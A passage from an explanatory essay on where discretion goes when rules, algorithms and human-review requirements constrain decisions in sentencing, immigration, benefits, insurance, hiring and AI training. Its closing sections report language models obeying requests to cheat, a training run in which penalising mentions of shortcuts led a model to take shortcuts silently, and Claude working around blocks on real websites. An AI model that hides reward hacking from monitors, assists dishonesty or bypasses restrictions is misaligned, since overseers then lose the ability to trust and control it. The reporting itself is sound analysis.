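Overriding a tool can also correct its mistakes. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) studied call workers who were shown a risk score that a technical glitch sometimes made wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, so at least some of their disagreement with the algorithm reflected useful knowledge.

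### Did anyone in Virginia manipulate the scores?

Virginia is also a good place to look for discretion moving down, because probation officers or prosecutors fill in the worksheets that produce the risk score, and the score is available during plea negotiations. A prosecutor who wanted a defendant imprisoned could have added a point or two, much as some federal prosecutors seem to have raised the amount of crack in their cases.

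Stevenson and Doleac looked for signs of this and found none. Scores did not visibly bunch on either side of the cut-off, though the scoring system produces unevenly distributed totals, which make bunching hard to see. They therefore also compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off and found no differences in age, race, criminal record or offence, which might have appeared if someone had been sorting them. The number of cases eligible for scoring also stayed steady when the tool came in, so prosecutors don't seem to have changed charges to avoid it.

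One likely reason is that judges could reject a recommendation they disliked, which they can't do with a mandatory minimum, so nobody needed to adjust the worksheets to get a different sentence. If Virginia had made its recommendations binding, the staff who filled in the worksheets would have had much more reason to do so.

Some cases also bypassed the tool. Only about 70% of the defendants who appeared eligible received a score. This is partly because the records don't show exactly who was eligible, but the sentencing commission's staff also said that scoring was less likely when the prosecutor had already negotiated a fixed sentence. Stevenson and Doleac don't report whether such deals became more common after 2002, so they may be an old practice that the tool never reached, rather than discretion displaced by the tool.

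### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

Officials with less independence than judges may rarely override an algorithm's recommendations. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whether to detain migrants while their cases proceed. *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2018) traces the idea to a 2009 ICE study, where the hope was that risk assessment would make decisions more uniform and reduce excessive detention.

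At first the tool could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the release option and made referrals much rarer, so the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

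Officers could still release people, but they had almost never overridden a recommendation to detain, and they did so only slightly more often once nearly everyone received one. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone. ICE changed its scoring of flight risk at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. Either way, the managers who changed the software had a large influence on who went free. This is stronger evidence than the Dutch histories that discretion moved up the hierarchy, because it shows how much decisions changed when officials altered the design.

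Before 2017, however, front-line officers overrode recommendations to *release* well over half the time, so the software was not imposing detention on a lenient group. *Punishing with Impunity*, a study based on data that ICE released under the Freedom of Information Act, describes a push towards detention at both levels. Over time the tool recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people, while officers' preference for detention defeated attempts at reform from above. Officers used their discretion to resist the tool when it was meant to limit detention, but resisted little when it called for more.

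The contrast with Kentucky and Virginia fits what Brayne and Christin saw in the police department and the court. Judges can reject a recommendation without asking a superior, while an ICE officer answers to a supervisor who can reverse the decision. But the ICE officers may have followed recommendations to detain because they agreed with them, so the difference in independence can't explain everything.

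### What an examiner can write down

Software can also restrict the reasons officials give, even when it leaves the final decision to them. Examiners who make the first decision on disability claims for the US Social Security Administration must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. A fixed series of screens and questions takes them through the five steps the regulations require. eCAT then produces a standard explanation of the decision, which becomes an important part of the record that judges see if the claimant appeals.

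Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that this gives the program's designers a hidden power. Suppose the law allows an examiner to reach a decision by either of two arguments, but the screens have room for only one. The examiner uses that one, and the explanation omits the other. A judge reading it later can't tell whether the examiner rejected the second argument or never had a chance to make it. The claimant can't challenge the omission because the file doesn't show it. ICE's change removed a possible outcome from the recommendations, but a change to eCAT could influence outcomes without removing any.

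Talbert's example is a change that the agency announced with version 9.0 of its software. It stopped examiners from inadvertently using medical-vocational rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The agency did not change the regulation. Talbert sees this as a change in how the legal standard worked across all cases. However, the word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was preventing mistakes. If examiners should never have used the rule that way, the designers removed an error rather than a legitimate choice.

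Talbert gives no figures on whether eCAT changed how many people received benefits. He shows how designers could narrow the reasoning that courts review, but not how often they have. He proposes that agencies disclose how such systems control the order of steps and the reasons available, and that they consider consulting the public before major changes. He would apply these proposals only to mandatory systems that affect important rights, limit lawful reasoning and shape the official record.

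### Are algorithms easier to inspect than people?

There is a good case that moving choices into software makes them more visible. Nobody could have looked up the Dutch grants department's policy on girls who sewed, because it existed only in officials' habits. If a programmer had written it into an algorithm, anyone with access could have found the line, and correcting it would have corrected every later decision. In Virginia, anyone who reads the worksheet can see that being under 30 counts more heavily than five earlier spells in prison. Judges also weigh age, but Stevenson and Doleac needed thousands of cases to estimate how much.

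Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that agencies deciding huge numbers of claims often treat similar people differently depending on which official gets the file. Lawsuits and new statutes have done little to fix this, while agencies' own quality controls have sometimes done better. Haim argues that algorithms can support those controls by guiding front-line staff and flagging likely errors. Groothuis and Svensson, cited by Bovens and Zouridis, found that decisions were legally sounder when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily.

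The ICE case supports this argument but also shows its main weakness. Hausman could measure the effect of the 2017 change because it happened in software on a known date, with a record of what the tool recommended and what officers did. If managers had just told officers to be tougher, outsiders would have found the effect much harder to trace. But ICE had used the tool since 2012, and migrants and their lawyers could not inspect its rules until Evans and Koulish obtained the algorithm and published it in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). Haim notes that agencies may be able to treat an algorithm as internal guidance, which they can change without public consultation and often without publishing anything.

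Algorithms are therefore easier to inspect than human judgement only if outsiders can see the rules and any changes to them. Kentucky's legislators put their recommendation in a public statute, so voters could object to it. Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to publish their decision trees online for the same reason. They also proposed hardship clauses, which let people point out circumstances that the software doesn't cover. These clauses give some discretion back to officials, but at a point where applicants know about it and can argue their case.

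Publishing the algorithm doesn't reveal the inputs. In the housing office, a published scoring rule would let the tenant's lawyer argue that the contractor's proxy was too narrow, but it wouldn't expose a caseworker's false entry. To find that, an auditor would have to check the entry against other evidence or talk to the tenant.

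## Does requiring a human reviewer restore judgement or move it again?

Someone who phoned the tenant would soon learn that her landlord had threatened to change the locks and had never sent a formal notice. Legislators in many countries require human review because they hope this kind of check will restore the judgement that officials lost to software. But other people decide where review is required and which cases reach reviewers, and managers decide how much time reviewers have, so reviewers can use their judgement only within those limits.

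### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. Organisations therefore have some choice between involving a human before the decision and offering one afterwards.

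Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that a reviewer can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The reviewer must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer must have for each case.

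These duties do not bind anyone yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and finished only one of the standards for high-risk systems. The amendments also weakened a duty that affects reviewers' training. Organisations must still take measures to help their staff understand AI well enough, but no longer have to ensure that they do.

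Article 22 still applies as written, though the European Commission has proposed loosening it. A court deciding whether a contract made automation necessary can currently consider whether a human could have done the job equally well. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) explains that, under the proposed change, the existence of a human alternative would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reported that member states' governments seemed to have dropped the changes to Article 22 from an early compromise text. The governments agreed their position in October 2026. Final negotiations with the European Parliament had not begun by late November, according to *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026).

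### Can reviewers do what the rules expect?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. The list is not complete, because he compiled it by searching legislation, academic work and news. Twenty of the texts restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that a human keeps discretion over the final decision, and ten of these concern American risk scores for defendants or families suspected of child neglect. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines this precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information for themselves.

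Green argues that people often can't do these things well. When London police used live facial recognition, officers judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explanations don't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

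Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how EU institutions use personal data, describes the study in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

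People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Green counts judges' harsher overrides of risk scores as examples. Because reviewers err in both directions, telling them to be more sceptical may prevent some mistakes and cause others. Green also points to a basic difficulty in asking staff to find errors in software that their agency bought because it predicts better than they do.

This evidence is strongest against using reviewers to check predictions for errors. It is weaker against using a reviewer who can add facts the software never had, such as the landlord's threat. Green doubts that people can combine such facts with a prediction properly, because in simulated cases judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight than they otherwise would. But those participants could not telephone anyone for more facts, and the call workers in the last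 section did catch some of the wrong scores.

### An easy rule to satisfy

Riikka Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing Control and Discretion*, warned that human oversight could become an "empty procedural shell" that organisations use to justify automation without protecting anyone's rights. She noted that lawmakers like human reviewers as a safeguard because they are easy to introduce and observe. An inspector can quickly check that a person signed every decision, but can't easily tell whether the person thought about any of them.

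Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that software is inflexible, so they add a human and expect the strengths of both. But they may get the weaknesses of both, such as a slow and biased process that still can't adapt to unusual cases.

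Crootof, Kaminski and Price also point out that existing laws influence whether organisations keep a human in the process. If a legal burden falls only on fully automated decisions, adding a nominal reviewer may be the easiest way to avoid it, and outsiders are unlikely to notice. American law creates a similar incentive for medical software. Since 2016, some programs that advise doctors have been exempt from regulation as medical devices if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice.

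Green's second criticism is that reviewers take the blame for decisions made above them. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the police investigation, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly. But they had not chosen the system, and the people who had could point to the officers as the safeguard that failed. The case shows that responsibility can move down to reviewers while the important choices stay with managers and vendors, though one case can't show how often this happens.

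The official European view has moved towards these criticisms. EDPS says that adding a human doesn't by itself improve decisions, and that organisations shouldn't use one to deflect accountability. It counts oversight as effective only if it has a real, positive effect on outcomes. It also rejects the assumption that reviewers have the authority to decide, since they may, for example, be afraid to overrule a system that could turn out to be right. When reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is deciding. The EDPS paper doesn't interpret the law, so this presumption is only advice, and it is stricter than the wording of Article 22.

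### Choosing which cases to review

Software often decides the clear cases alone and sends the doubtful ones to a person. Whoever defines "doubtful" then controls who gets a human's attention. The EDPS warns that a system may have no mechanism for passing a case on, even when it registers high uncertainty, so unusual cases may never reach a reviewer. Designers have to build that mechanism, which means deciding in advance what counts as unusual.

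Suppose the housing office now lets its software decide most applications for rent grants, while a person reviews those that score close to the threshold of 70. The office has one reviewer, who has 150 hours for the job. The manager chooses how close to 70 a score must be for the application to be reviewed.

| Scores sent to the reviewer | Cases | Minutes for each |
|---|---|---|
| 68 to 72 | 150 | 60 |
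| 65 to 75 | 300 | 30 |
| 55 to 85 | 900 | 10 |

The tenant scored 66. Under the narrowest band, the software rejects her and nobody looks at her case. Under the middle band, the reviewer has half an hour, enough to read the file and phone her. The widest band gives three times as many people a review as the middle one, but the reviewer has only ten minutes for each. That isn't long enough for a call, so the reviewer sees little besides her score. Under all three bands, the council could truthfully announce that a human reviews every borderline case.

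Thresholds can also direct attention well. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest score, and one read the rest. Lång and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading*, reported that 244 cancers were detected this way among about 40,000 women, compared with 203 in a group of the same size where two radiologists read every scan, as is standard. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was the same. The trial didn't test software working alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed. But it does show that radiologists can read fewer scans twice without missing more cancers.

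### Minutes and targets

In the United States, insurance rules in many states expect a doctor to examine a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that, for some claims, the insurer Cigna used software to flag treatments that didn't match the listed diagnosis, and doctors signed off the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. If the figures are right, the doctors kept the formal power to approve any claim, but the people who designed the process left them no time to use it.

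Targets can have the same effect as a lack of time. The insurer UnitedHealth owned a company that used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need rehabilitation. *UnitedHealth Pushed Employees to Follow an Algorithm* (Ross and Herman, STAT, 2023) reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not determine coverage. But an employee with that target has little freedom to disagree with the prediction, even if the job description allows it, so a manager who set the target could decide thousands of cases without reading them.

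Regulators might try to prevent this by requiring reviewers to disagree more. Green notes that European and British guidance already treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. But a count of overrides is a poor measure of judgement. For example, software might get 50 out of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong.

| What the reviewer does | Overrides | Wrong decisions afterwards |
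|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 50 |
| Finds and corrects every error | 50 | 0 |
| Overrides 50 decisions at random | 50 | about 95 |

The second and third reviewers have identical override rates. The third corrects two or three mistakes by luck and spoils about 47 good decisions, leaving nearly twice as many errors as the reviewer who did nothing. If managers set a quota of 50 overrides, a busy reviewer could meet it the way the third reviewer does. Auditors would need to check a sample of the cases, or slip in cases with known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

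### Deciding that the rule does not apply

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to commission an independent audit for race and sex bias each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. It doesn't require human review, but it applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. An employer is therefore outside the law if a human plays a large enough part in the decision, and the employer itself judges whether that is the case.

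The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. The tool must produce a score or similar output that the employer relies on alone, weights more than any other criterion or uses to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The law applies if an employer gives a computer score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a CV 25%. It no longer applies if the employer changes the score and the interview to 38% each and the CV to 24%, although applicants would hardly notice the difference. Only the employer knows the weights, and it doesn't have to tell anyone if it concludes that it is exempt.

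For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for evidence that 391 employers were complying. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool or decided that their tool wasn't covered. An outsider can't tell which, a situation the paper calls "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported that every group's selection rate was more than 80% of the most favoured group's, a common rule of thumb for fairness. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, though the study can't establish this.

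In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the audits and similarly blamed unclear definitions, including of who counts as an independent auditor. Weak enforcement made matters worse. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Some of what looks like discretion in New York may therefore be undetected non-compliance.

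The AI Act gives developers a similar choice but makes it more visible. A developer can conclude that a system in a listed area such as recruitment isn't high-risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human's assessment. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption. Developers who claim it must document their reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The EU's amending regulation simplified the paperwork but kept both requirements. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning. New York has no equivalent list of employers who decided they were exempt.

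For AI inside regulated products, the 2026 changes give more weight to what the developer says the system is for. A system counts as a safety component if the developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it is intended only to improve performance or convenience. That distinction will often be reasonable, but it gives developers a reason to describe a system's purpose carefully.

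### The court looks behind the formal decision

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on one way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. After a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but refused to reveal how it weighted each fact, calling this a trade secret. It also argued that Article 22 did not apply to the score because the bank had made the decision.

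If that argument had succeeded, the applicant would have been stuck, because the bank that made the formal decision didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score, and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing. In December 2023, the Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court said a narrower reading would create a gap in people's protection.

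The ruling makes it harder to escape Article 22 by splitting a decision between two organisations. The Court looked for the point where the outcome was really settled, as researchers on federal sentencing had to do when they started from the arrest instead of the recommended sentence. But it did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". A bank might add a second criterion and argue that the score was now just one factor, much as a New York employer could change its weights. To test that argument, a court would need to know how often the bank lends to people with low scores.

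### When a reviewer can really decide

Some forms of review have done better than rules that merely require a person, such as making reviewers think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply got a suggestion with an explanation, but still followed some. They also liked these designs least, so an organisation that chose review software by staff preference might pick a worse one. The task had low stakes, and it doesn't show how a caseworker with a long queue would behave.

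Green concedes that such methods may improve review but doubts they can fix it. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to show evidence that it suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to approve the justification. This would shift attention from the reviewer to the officials who set the terms of the review.

Courts can also examine those terms afterwards. In the Netherlands, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Turki reports that the court found in favour of three of them on whether a human had meaningfully intervened. Employees had handled the decisions, but nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or the authority to change the result.

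Cases like this depend on people being able to find out how a company reached its decisions. In a separate case, six Uber drivers used their right of access to personal data to ask how the company's systems matched, paid and rated them. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute, which Turki summarises, the Commission's proposals would make such requests easier to refuse. An employer could refuse, for example, by saying that a worker wanted the data for an employment dispute rather than to protect their privacy. The study applied the proposals to past cases, so its conclusion is a prediction about how courts would rule. If it is right, companies whose human review is a formality would be less likely to be found out.

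## When an AI model or agent is restricted, where do its choices go?

Developers also write rules for the AI itself. A large language model, the kind of program behind Claude and ChatGPT, can respond to almost any request in ordinary language, so its developer can't write a rule for each one. Instead, developers train the model to follow a specification, a set of principles or rules such as "avoid harm" or "respect privacy". Unlike Virginia's worksheet, which gave every offender a definite score, a list of principles often doesn't settle what the answer should be.

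### Principles that conflict or run out

In a common training method, people called annotators see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers annotators would prefer. They then adjust the language model so its answers get higher scores from the reward model. In some versions, another language model replaces the annotators and compares answers against the written principles.

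*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines how much freedom this gives annotators. Suppose someone asks what to do about a headache, and the specification tells the model to be helpful and to refer people to experts. "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful answer, but "see a doctor" follows the second principle better. The principles conflict, so the annotator decides which one takes priority. For other pairs, there is a consensus because all the principles that favour either answer favour the same one. When no principle favours either answer, which Buyl and colleagues call indifference, the annotator can choose for any reason.

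Annotators have sometimes had little guidance beyond the principles, or no principles at all. Anthropic, which makes Claude, largely let the annotators of an early dataset "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, selected annotators partly for how well they agreed with its own researchers.

A developer who tightens the specification may only exchange one kind of gap for another. Buyl and colleagues argue that adding principles leaves fewer pairs of responses without guidance but probably creates more conflicts. Narrower principles conflict less but apply to fewer cases. For example, a developer could replace "avoid harm" with "don't recommend doses of prescription drugs". The new rule would rarely conflict with being helpful, but it would give no guidance on most other dangers. This is a small version of the hydraulic thesis, though Buyl and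 colleagues support it by reasoning, not measurement.

### What annotators did with their freedom

Buyl and colleagues measured how annotators had used their discretion in two public datasets of human choices, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so the researchers borrowed 21 from another project, including "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". For each pair of answers, they asked the OpenAI model GPT-4o which answer fitted each principle better, or whether neither did. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either every principle that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either answer.

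The first measure is how often an annotator went against a consensus, which Buyl and colleagues call arbitrary. The second uses the conflicts to give each principle a weight, much as chess ratings turn the results of games into a number for each player. If two principles have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the chance that the annotator sides with the first is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*w*₁ − *w*₂)))

If one principle's weight is 1 higher than another's, it should therefore win 73% of their conflicts, and if its weight is 2 higher, it should win 88%. To compare two annotators, Buyl and colleagues rank the principles by each annotator's weights and calculate the percentage of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 0%, and two random rankings would score about 50%.

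The table compares people with reward models trained on their choices, and with language models before and after training on the reward models' scores. Llama-3 and Mistral are small models that anyone can download.

| | Against consensus, Anthropic data | Against consensus, PKU data | Ranking differs from people's, Anthropic data | Ranking differs from people's, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | | |
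| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3, before | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3, after | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral, before | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral, after | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

The reward models matched people's priorities fairly well, but training on their scores did not bring the language models any closer to those priorities. The small changes in the table are within the margin of error. Annotators had considerable freedom to decide which principles should take priority, yet their decisions seem to have had little effect on how the final model ranked those principles.

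These figures are less alarming than they look, for several reasons. The annotators had never seen the 21 principles, so it is harsh to call their choices arbitrary for conflicting with those principles. GPT-4o decided what each principle favoured, and some of the disagreements may be its mistakes. Buyl and colleagues also tested the language models by asking which of two answers was better, which may not reveal how the models write their own answers. A coin toss would go against the consensus half the time, so Llama-3's 67% may mean that it handled the question badly, not that it had firm priorities different from people's. All these models are also old by 2026 standards.

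The study identifies several places where someone or something can decide what a principle means. It can't show that discretion moved between them, because nobody tightened a specification and then repeated the measurements.

### Is a model like a prosecutor?

Buyl and colleagues compare this process with judging. Judges also apply broad principles to unforeseen cases, balance conflicting rights, and try to treat like cases alike while allowing for unusual circumstances. The comparison explains well why written principles can't remove all discretion. But the hydraulic thesis is mainly about prosecutors, and it holds only if they have a reason to use the power that judges lose.

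Prosecutors often have reasons to work around a restriction, since they have caseloads to clear and some have elections to win. A language model has no caseload or career, and a reprimand would not worry it. Training has made some responses more likely than others, and those tendencies may be strong, but a model that can't give one answer won't necessarily look for another way to get the same result. If its choices do shift, the cause may be what its training rewarded, or people who still want the result, such as the developer's staff or the user.

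Models also act on a much larger scale than individual prosecutors. Only a minority of federal prosecutors seem to have steered crack cases over the 280-gram threshold, and bargaining changed differently in St Paul and Minneapolis, but a tendency in a widely used model can affect millions of conversations at once. Buyl and colleagues contrast this with legal precedent, which develops case by case and gives higher courts time to correct mistakes. However, a developer can correct a model everywhere, whereas New Jersey's court had to deal with 21 county prosecutors.

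The biggest advantage of studying a model is that researchers can rerun it on the same case. Piehl and Bushway had to estimate what sentence a defendant would have received without a plea bargain. A researcher could submit the same complaint to an airline's refund software 500 times with a $100 limit on refunds and 500 times without one. If the limit led the software to issue pairs of $90 refunds, the comparison would show it directly.

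Such a test isolates the model's part in the outcome, so it would not show whether customers learn to split one complaint into two or staff start approving large refunds by hand. Many of the shifts in the courts came from negotiation between people, which rerunning a model would not reproduce. The results also apply only if the model behaves in the test as it does in use.

### Rules, examples and vague goals

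People can use the freedom they give a machine to get a result they would rather not ask for openly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with dice. Participants saw ten rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so someone with average luck would earn 35 cents honestly or 60 cents by reporting ten sixes.

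In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it. Some of those with a machine had to write a rule for every possible roll, so cheating meant specifying something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". Others trained the machine by picking one of three sets of example reports, which were accurate, sometimes inflated or always six. A third group set a goal on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The second study gave 801 people similar options but let those with a machine decide whether to use it. The two studies had almost the same results.

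| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for a machine | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train a machine | about 50% |
| Set a goal for a machine | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. A person who turns a dial towards profit never has to say which rolls to misreport. The machine's design determines the false numbers, so the person can treat the details as someone else's doing. This can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

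The 15% figure also needs careful interpretation. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they chose the one at the accuracy end, so a random choice would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Some participants may have chosen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise, without realising that it amounted to cheating. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

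In the second study, about half of people handed the task to a machine whether or not they could instruct it vaguely. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so when they could. People cheated more when they could be vague, but they did not seem to seek out the chance. This is evidence against a strong version of the hydraulic thesis, in which people move to whichever channel best hides their choice.

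People can instruct modern language models in ordinary sentences, which could be as vague as the dial. But when 390 people wrote such instructions, only about a quarter said they had asked for any cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Requests to cheat were not significantly more common when the instructions were for a machine than when they were for a person. Having to put a request into words may discourage dishonesty even when nobody requires a precise rule.

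Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to 975 people and to several language models. When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half the people refused and reported honestly, although they would have earned more by obeying, while the language models overwhelmingly obeyed. Replacing a human assistant with one of these models therefore removed a decision point, the assistant's freedom to refuse, in most cases without moving it elsewhere. Adding a specific ban on misreporting die rolls reduced the cheating but usually didn't end it. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well out of date, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current models.

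None of these experiments restricted people who had previously been free to cheat, so they don't demonstrate displacement. But they suggest what could happen if a company banned only explicit instructions to mislead customers. A manager could still set a sales target and leave the software to find a way to meet it.

### Shortcuts and workarounds

A developer's own restrictions can have a similar effect on a model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent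 Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the work itself became 26% more common. In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

This could happen without any intent to hide. Suppose, for example, that a model earns 10 points whenever its work passes an automatic check. Proper work passes 60% of the time and a shortcut passes 90%. The developer then deducts 5 points whenever the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut.

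| What the model does | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task properly | 6 | 6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 9 | 4 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 9 | 9 |

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Before the penalty, mentioning a shortcut doesn't affect the score. Afterwards, silent shortcuts score highest, so they become more common even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. If the developer could detect every shortcut and deduct 5 points for it, proper work would score highest. If the developer caught only half of the silent shortcuts, those shortcuts would still average 6.5 points, slightly more than proper work.

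This resembles the invented housing office after the council banned overrides. The rule stopped the visible form of a choice and removed the record of it, but the pressure towards the old result stayed the same. That pressure came from a caseworker's wish to help a tenant in the housing office, and it comes from the scoring system in the model's case.

Restricting actions can also redirect an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. When something blocked the task, Claude mostly worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases had very little real-world effect.

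Whether this counts as displaced discretion depends on what the instructions allowed. An agent that fails to open a file may not be permitted to see it, or may only be using a tool that can't read it. If nobody has said which, an agent that tries another route is choosing among actions the instructions left open. If the instructions forbid access, trying another route breaks the rule, just as a New York employer breaks the audit law by ignoring it. A Korean-language summary of the findings, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports that Anthropic thought clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of the cases.

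This doesn't require intent either. If training mostly rewards finished tasks, it may strengthen a general tendency to keep trying, which is useful when a web page fails to load but harmful when someone put the obstacle there on purpose. This explanation is plausible but not established. The company also selected these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases aren't evidence of how often Claude stops when it should.

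### Who checks an agent's work?

A person who uses a chatbot can read each answer before acting on it, but an agent is useful largely because nobody has to approve every step. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop watching, the work of checking moves to the software around the model, which limits what the agent can touch, records what it does and determines when it must pause. They call this the reduced-supervision paradox, because agents become more useful as people supervise them less, but accountability then depends more on whatever replaces that supervision.

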